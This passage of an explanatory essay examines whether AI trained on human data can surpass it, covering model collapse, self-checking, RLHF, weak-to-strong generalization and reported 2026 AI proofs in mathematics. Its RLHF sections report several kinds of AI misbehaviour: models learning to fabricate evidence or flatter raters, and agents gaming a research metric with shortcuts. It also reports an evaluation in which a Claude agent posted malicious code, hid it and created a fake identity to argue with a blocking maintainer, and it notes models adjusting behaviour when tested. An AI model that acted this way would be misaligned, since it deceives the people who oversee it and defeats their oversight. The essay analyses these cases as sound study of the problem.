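The most important objection to the experiment is that companies don't throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding new synthetic data to the existing data. It used short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. For the smallest model, with 9 million parameters, the loss on held-out stories was as follows.

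| Model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| First model | 1.82 |
| Fourth model, data added each round | 1.74 |
| Fourth model, data replaced each round | 2.39 |
| Tenth model, data replaced each round | 2.91 |
| Tenth model, data replaced, temperature 0.3 | 9.85 |

The slight improvement when data accumulated may just result from longer training on a larger data set, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow to the same size, the fourth model's loss was still 2.18.

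They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If data accumulate, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, and squaring reduces their effect on the error to 1/i². Keeping the data therefore limits the damage, but in this simple case the synthetic data never do any good.

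Keeping the original data does not fully preserve rare cases, either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, details such as glasses faded from the generated images even though the original photographs stayed in the training set.

### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. One team had seen an image model's error double over five rounds and then level off, and called this collapse because the error had risen. Another team looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic, mainly because they assume that developers delete the real data, but they take the loss of rare cases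 seriously. (Two of them also worked on the experiments with accumulating data, so this is not a neutral verdict.)

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites a result that collapse can persist even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. Such data could become harder to find. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) estimates, partly by projection, that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered.

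*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its mathematical setting, a model collapses if its data can be traced back to a model with no stable source of information. A model that learns only from synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that generated the text had a stable source.

The largest practical test had encouraging results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third reworded web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. A model with 7 billion parameters did the rewording, and larger models did not necessarily write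 better training text. Training only on reworded pages was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse.

Rewording a page adds no reliable facts, so the speed-up presumably comes from making the same information easier to learn. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of synthetic data and only models of up to 3 billion parameters. As of 2026, the evidence suggests that developers can avoid outright collapse by keeping real data and choosing synthetic data carefully, but the gradual loss of rare knowledge remains a risk.

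### Filtering the output

Developers usually discard a model's bad output before training on the rest, which can make the model improve rather than get worse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Without a filter, the digits became unrecognisable. When an outside verifier removed the unrealistic images in each round, the final digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

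The extra quality came from the verifier, which contained more information about digits than the model did. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that the model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier tends to accept answers near 10.5. A model that starts at 12 will improve as filtering moves it towards 10.5, but a model that starts at 10.2 will get worse. In their analysis, the verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges but not the value it converges to.

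### When a model can mark its own work

The hardest case for self-training is a model that has to act as its own verifier. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then checks its answers, accepting 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it accepted, 64% are right, so training on them should push its accuracy from 40% towards 64%. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the accuracy among accepted answers is

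pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is greater than p whenever a is greater than b, so the check can be quite poor as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

The improvement, 24 points in this example, is the generation-verification gap. It doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the model could already tell some right answers from wrong ones but wasn't using that ability when it answered. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes the leading explanation as "hidden knowledge" that is hard to access. A model can also check itself by voting among several of its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that on three sets of problems, a model's most common answer was right more often than a single answer, so the model can learn from the most common one.

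*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much base models from several families gain from checking their own answers. Each model generated 128 answers to each question and then checked them. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from most kinds of check, even though they got some answers right. With the more reliable checks, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

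The gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues measured it on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The table shows the results for three Qwen-2 models, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
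| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model could take advantage of this, nearly tripling its accuracy by filtering its own answers. The smaller models evidently could not check a grid reliably, even when the instructions explained how. For trivia, Song and colleagues think checking adds almost nothing because a model either learned the fact or didn't.

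Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this is too simple. They taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost recall much faster than recognition. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers showed a similar pattern, and the gap depended on how much had been written about each subject.

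The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to reject wrong answers that someone else had supplied, while Song and colleagues asked them to reject their own, which a model is likely to find plausible. Self-training needs the second ability. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they changed a fact in the training text, models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new as correct, so a model's own check may not remove outdated answers. Recognising a half-remembered fact only recovers something that was in the data, whereas checking a sudoku solution or a proof can lead a model to an answer that nobody had written down.

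### Why the gains run out

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, checking and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The example of the 100 questions shows why. The model accepted 18 wrong answers as correct. If its checking doesn't change, it will accept all 18 again, and the second round will bring no improvement.

The answers also became less varied. The models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts, but fewer when allowed many. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this loss of diversity among the main obstacles. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that self-improvement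 still consistently levels off and that models' checks on themselves are fragile.

Better checking can delay this. In one comparison, three kinds of self-check each improved the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three improved it by 3.7. A stronger model can also do the checking. But when Song and colleagues kept the same checker and used increasingly better models to write the answers, the gap shrank, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. As a model improves, its mistakes will therefore tend to become too hard to spot for any checker that doesn't improve with it, possibly including humans.

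## Training on human judgements of work better than the judges' own

No verifier can score an essay or a piece of advice, so companies rely heavily on people's judgement to train models for such work. According to version (c) of the argument, training stops improving a model once humans can no longer judge what it does. This is partly true, but a model's abilities are not necessarily limited to what people can judge.

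### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, gives OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard version, which has three steps:

1. A base model learns to copy answers that people have written.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer.
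3. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2.2 means 90%.

The first step is imitation learning, but the other two can take a model beyond its demonstrations, because people can often pick the better of two answers without being able to write either. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), models trained on such comparisons wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had learned only from examples.

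The judges don't have to be very reliable. According to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, two InstructGPT raters comparing the same answers agreed only about 73% of the time. Suppose often careless judges prefer the correct answer in just 60% of comparisons. Their random errors cancel for the same reason they do in noisy labels, so the reward model still scores the correct answer 0.41 higher. Reinforcement learning keeps making that answer more common, and the model can end up right far more often than any of its judges.

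Errors that the judges share don't cancel out. In 1980 most doctors believed that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, but a bacterium caused most of them. Suppose a company had trained a language model that year with doctors as the judges, and 90% of them preferred the answer "stress and acid" to "a bacterial infection". The reward model would have scored the wrong answer 2.2 higher. If two of the model's eight answers had been "a bacterial infection", their advantage would have been about −1.73 and that of the six wrong answers about +0.58, so each round of training would have made the correct answer rarer.

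The model could also have learned to persuade the doctors by deceiving them. Suppose they prefer the bacterial answer in 10% of comparisons when it has no supporting argument, 40% when it has a sound one, and 60% when it cites an invented clinical trial. The version with the invented trial gets the highest score, so training teaches the model to fabricate evidence, even though the answer's conclusion is right. People also tend to favour long answers and answers that agree with them, and Naru News points out that a reward model can copy these biases.

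If AlphaGo had been trained on the approval of expert commentators, it would have learned to avoid move 37, which they thought was a blunder.

### When checking is easier than doing

For some tasks, people can recognise work far better than any they could produce. A computer needed nearly 900 divisions to factorise Yudkowsky's eight-digit product, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. Mathematicians can often follow a proof line by line even if they could never have found it. In both cases, the work contains everything the judge needs to check it, and the standard doesn't depend on how clever the author was. A human judge's limits therefore hardly matter for such tasks, except that some proofs may be too long for anyone to have the patience to check, which is one reason to use a proof checker.

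A plan to keep a country's pension system solvent for 40 years is harder to judge. A reader can check the arithmetic, but whether the plan works depends on birth rates, wages and what later governments do, none of which is in the document. A plan that will succeed and one that will fail may look equally good even to the best economists, and the outcome won't be known until decades after the training run has ended.

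Judges who approve good plans more often than bad ones can still help at first, as can a model's imperfect check on its own answers. But once the model writes only plans that the judges approve, training on their approval no longer favors the plans that work.

Much valuable work is harder to check than a factorisation but easier to check than a pension plan. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Tests can show that the program produces the right output on the cases tested, but people could not reliably tell whether it does what the user intended or is safe to run.

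### Teachers weaker than their students

Human judgements that contain many mistakes may still be useful for training a model that has already learned most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, training on the judgements only has to pick out that representation from the model's many others, not create it.

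Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to test this, but they had no superhuman model to supervise. They replaced the human judge with a small language model and used a larger one as the student. First they trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They call this the ceiling, and define the performance gap recovered, or PGR, as

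PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% of the photographs right. A stronger network got 64.2% right after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. Its PGR was therefore 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

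The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered | With larger students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions | more than 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | rose |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close | fell |
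| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | stayed poor |

The student models did better than their teachers in almost every setting. On the task closest to how companies train chatbots, though, they closed the smallest share of the gap between their teachers' performance and their own full ability. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work badly for superhuman models without improvements.

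They improved some results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. On the language questions, with the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to train a series of models, each taught by a slightly smaller one. Neither method helped on every task, and training in series did not improve how well the student predicted preferences.

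The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good counterexample to the idea that a learner can't do better than its labels. It is much weaker evidence about superhuman performance, because people already do these tasks well and the student models had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about similar ones. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out with a few flawed labels.

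### Which mistakes the student copies

Two teachers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this by making sets of labels that were wrong equally often but in different ways. A student trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than the labels, but when the errors followed a pattern that the student could easily learn, it copied them and hardly improved on the teacher.

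In the most extreme version, the researchers ended every question with a sentence revealing the teacher's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 for the original questions. This is worrying because a language model trained on human text is very good at predicting what people will say. Small models' mistakes seem harder to copy, since the largest students agreed with those mistakes least, so the experiments may make human supervision look more promising than it is.

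Theory published since then has made the difference between random and systematic errors more precise. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified network whose parameters are at a distance D from the ideal ones. Once the student is fairly close, the teacher's labels pull it towards the ideal with a strength of at least

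μD² − φD.

Here μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ bounds how far the teacher's systematic errors can distort that pull. The expression is positive only when D exceeds φ/μ. If μ is 2 and φ is 0.2, the labels reliably help until D falls to 0.1, after which the teacher's bias may stop further progress. More labels from the same teacher would not remove the bias.

In this setting, a student that starts from random parameters fails even with correct labels, because it never gets close enough for the pull to work. Pre-training, the earlier training on large amounts of unlabelled data, brings it close enough. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of real language models saved at different points in pre-training. The models began to surpass weak teachers only after enough pre-training, and the change was fairly abrupt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak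 Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with scarce or noisy rewards.

Under favourable conditions, the student can greatly outperform the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simple kind of network in which the student's error can be proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. They also identify conditions in which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. The student doesn't have to be the larger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as the teacher and a limited number of labelled examples. These examples contain too little information for the student to reproduce the teacher exactly,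 which can help the student.

A teacher's blind spots do more lasting damage than its random errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows, for linear regression, that a student can filter out much of the teacher's random error, but that anything the teacher cannot represent immediately limits how well the student can perform. To match the labels, the student has to ignore information it could have learned from. In the ulcer example, a model that had found signs of infection in the medical literature would have learned to leave them out.

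It also matters whether teacher and student know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether such differences explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training by a teacher with 70%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that the most accurate teacher is not always the best one, because a teacher's value depends on which of its errors the student will inherit, and this varies between students. For human supervision, this suggests that a slightly less accurate judge whose mistakes follow no pattern the model can learn could be a better teacher than an expert with one consistent prejudice.

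*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a more hopeful reason why models might correct human errors. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. If raters reward honest answers except for a few lapses, "be honest" is a simpler rule than one that includes every lapse, so the model may learn to be honest. But "say what the rater already believes" is also a simple rule, and it will fit the feedback better if raters consistently reward flattery.

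Training for too long can undo the benefit. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in students much larger than their teachers, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete. They could find the best time to stop by testing the student on correct answers, but these aren't available for work that nobody can judge.

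### Gains that do not carry over

Most of these experiments test the student on examples similar to the ones it learned from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of human comparisons and tested them on other collections about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. The students had 8 billion parameters and the teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the collection it was trained on but by only 0.52 points on another.

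Another student had a PGR of more than 1,500% on its own collection but a negative score for transfer to a different one. The huge percentage mostly reflects a weakness of the measure, which divides the student's gain over the teacher by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. When that gap is tiny, a small gain can look enormous.

Le and colleagues got more balanced results by keeping the student's internal representations close to what they were before training. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, although one student trained with it scored 2.61 points below its weak teacher on an unfamiliar collection. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confident but wrong labels are especially harmful when conditions change. This is a concern with expert judges, who may be most confident about the things their whole profession gets wrong.

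AI agents achieved the highest reported PGR, 0.97, in an Anthropic experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people who spent seven days tuning four existing methods reached 0.23. One of the agents' better methods checked, without using labels, whether the student was consistent. If the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, it should give A the same chance when the two are shown in the opposite order.

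However, the agents had help that nobody supervising superhuman work would have. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back the PGR, which can be calculated only with the correct answers. So although their methods learned from a weak teacher, the agents found those methods using feedback based on the correct answers. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

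### Easy problems and hard ones

People could also label only the problems they can judge reliably and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. Puzzles have difficulty ratings on the same kind of scale as players, and the cut-offs for easy puzzles ranged from 800 to 1300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles above 2000, they did about as well as they had with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. Results were better on language questions, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

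Later work also found that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grows. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the problems in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found this pattern in models of different families and sizes. The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models on harder problems than they had trained on, such as five-step plans after training on three-step ones. Every method except plain supervised training improved results on the harder problems, and the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier generally did best.

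People can probably train a model to do good work somewhat beyond what they can judge. To go much further, they would need a judge of harder work, and the obvious candidate is the model they have just trained. Each model could then supervise a slightly more capable one. The chess experiment with intermediate models is a small success for this idea, but each model can also pass its biases to the next.

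### A limit on capability and a limit on oversight

A model can keep improving after it surpasses its human judges, because it also learns from text, recorded outcomes and verifiers. The share of training that depends on human ratings may be shrinking. Lambert says that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pre-training on balance, and that models practise in around a million environments. A model that learns to program by having its programs tested will keep improving at programming whether or not anyone can judge its essays.

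Weak judgement can still keep people from benefiting from what a model has learned. Suppose a model has learned from outcomes to forecast wages and birth rates better than any economist, and its makers then train it to write pension plans that ministers approve. It may well be able to predict which plans will fail, but its reward depends on what the ministers like. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at predicting their reactions. Its plans could stop improving once the ministers can't recognise a better one, or get worse while looking better, even as the model learns more about pensions.

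Version (c) is therefore plausible as a limit on a model's performance at a task where approval is the only reward, but wrong as a general limit on what the model can do. Burns and colleagues describe such a case, in which a superhuman model trained on human labels gives the answer a human would give, so its output does not show its better knowledge. Anyone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model had stopped improving at the human level.

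The experiment with Anthropic's agents includes a mild example of high scores without the intended result. The researchers wanted ways to learn from a weak teacher. On the mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without learning from the teacher. On the programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model, then which models' solutions were usually right. These shortcuts took considerable skill but were useless for the research.

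In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a much more serious warning about RLHF in a series of lectures in Toronto. He had helped invent the method and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the event, regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it gives a model an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. Hinton said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

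Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a maintainer of the software blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the request was reasonable. Much as in the invented clinical trial, the person's approval became one more thing to obtain. A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is, or that training on human approval caused it.

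Testing may not reveal the problem either. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A good test result, like a high rating, may therefore show only that the system gave the evaluator what they were looking for.

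Christiano does not expect the limits of human judgement to hold back capability. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he also told the Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. These are one expert's estimates and do not follow from the experiments above. But Christiano takes the weakness of human judges very seriously, and his conclusion is still nearly the opposite of version (c)'s.

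According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves, in which case people will have to judge whether it works.

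## What AI systems trained on human data had achieved by December 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Open problems are a clean test of the argument because the training data contain no solutions to copy, and even the best mathematicians have failed to find one. People also don't have to judge a machine's proofs themselves, because a proof checker such as Lean can check them.

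### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

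OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a system of AI agents had proved that blowup can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spiralling inwards and stretching into a long, thin shape, and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

Rearranging the equation shows why an outside force helps:

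f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u.

A mathematician can write down almost any flow, including one that blows up, and use this formula to find the force that would produce it. But the force normally becomes infinite too, which isn't allowed. The proof needs a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

OpenAI's staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet.

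About 100 agents first solved an easier problem in around 50 hours, proving that blowup can happen in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the company's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on in new prompts.

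The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes produced 130 billion tokens, very roughly 100 billion words. A person writing 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 50,000 years to write that much. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

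Another model then spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean, so Lean apparently confirmed the result and did not guide the search. During those 88 hours, the agents had to rely mostly on running code and on the 2.7 million messages they sent each other. This system evidently got much further than the small models described earlier, which stopped improving after two or three rounds of checking their own work.

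### Whose idea it was

The proof set off a bitter dispute about credit. If the decisive idea came from people, the proof is weaker evidence that a machine can go beyond them.

Some of the ideas certainly came from people. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone but says its strategy is closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested in papers that OpenAI cites. Scientific American also credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the approach. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up.

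Tao (2026), one of the best-known living mathematicians, explained Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy on the social network Mastodon. They start with a simple flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates. They then add a finer ripple to that one, and so on. In their own work, the outside force was always too rough to qualify.

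The dispute is about a later step. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had been extending the same strategy. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof of blowup with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes this proof, too, as building on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says the rumours that OpenAI had heard were about this proof. He found it suspicious that OpenAI's solution also used an outside force, because hardly anyone else was using that approach.

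Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. According to Live Science, he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on them and did not get an answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly, which Buckmaster disputes. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Live Science also reports that, according to OpenAI, Buckmaster's prompts from the two months before could not have influenced the model. This would exclude the drafts that mattered most, since he and Alpöge made their breakthrough in mid-August.

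Outsiders can't determine whether OpenAI's model learned from the drafts. Even if it did, the drafts contained a proof for a fluid without viscosity. Viscosity smooths out motion and is the main thing that makes blowup difficult, so the agents would still have had to deal with it. The arguments in the drafts also had significant AI input, according to Tao, who notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form. The dispute is therefore between two teams of people and AI systems. Only the earlier strategy clearly came from people alone. It was public, and no person had carried it through to a Navier–Stokes proof.

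### Blowup without a push

*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, by Howlett, reported in September that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. They again used AI heavily and provided a Lean version.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that this proof follows one of the expected paths. The first step is to numerically compute an approximate flow that is "discretely self-similar", meaning that it keeps repeating its own pattern on a smaller scale. The second is to prove that an exact solution lies close to that flow.

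A little arithmetic shows how such a flow can reach infinite speed. The equations allow a pattern to repeat at half the size if it moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second, all the cycles together take

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

and the speed doubles in each of them, so it passes every limit before the 4/3 seconds are up. The energy doesn't become infinite, because the moving region has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it carries half as much energy as in the cycle before. Anyone in the field could do this arithmetic. The difficulty was to find a flow that actually behaves this way.

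### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released an even more famous result on the same day. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how closely a standard formula predicts the number of primes. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. (It is actually off by 38,263.)

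The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a large family of similar functions. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, which runs to about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. A person who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 12 years to finish.

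Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Two of the proof checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release. The most important thing for people to check was that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, because the code could have been a correct proof of something else. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

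The human contribution was larger here than in OpenAI's search. Alpöge is an expert in number theory and had worked with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had a plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the right version of the real problem, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline starts on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November.

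Alpöge's main example of Claude's contribution concerns an old argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. The argument depends on making a function vanish many times at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating this with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

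Claude had produced an earlier result with less expert help. In August, Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had made progress on a closely related question about the zeros. The model raised the known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians studied the result afterwards. Anthropic said it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

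Most forecasters predicted later dates than Anthropic did. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a group of successful forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was around 2035 just before the announcement.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil also announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready. Torres (2026) adds in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If Masullo can repair it, one person will have come close to doing the same thing without AI.

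### Complexity and cryptography

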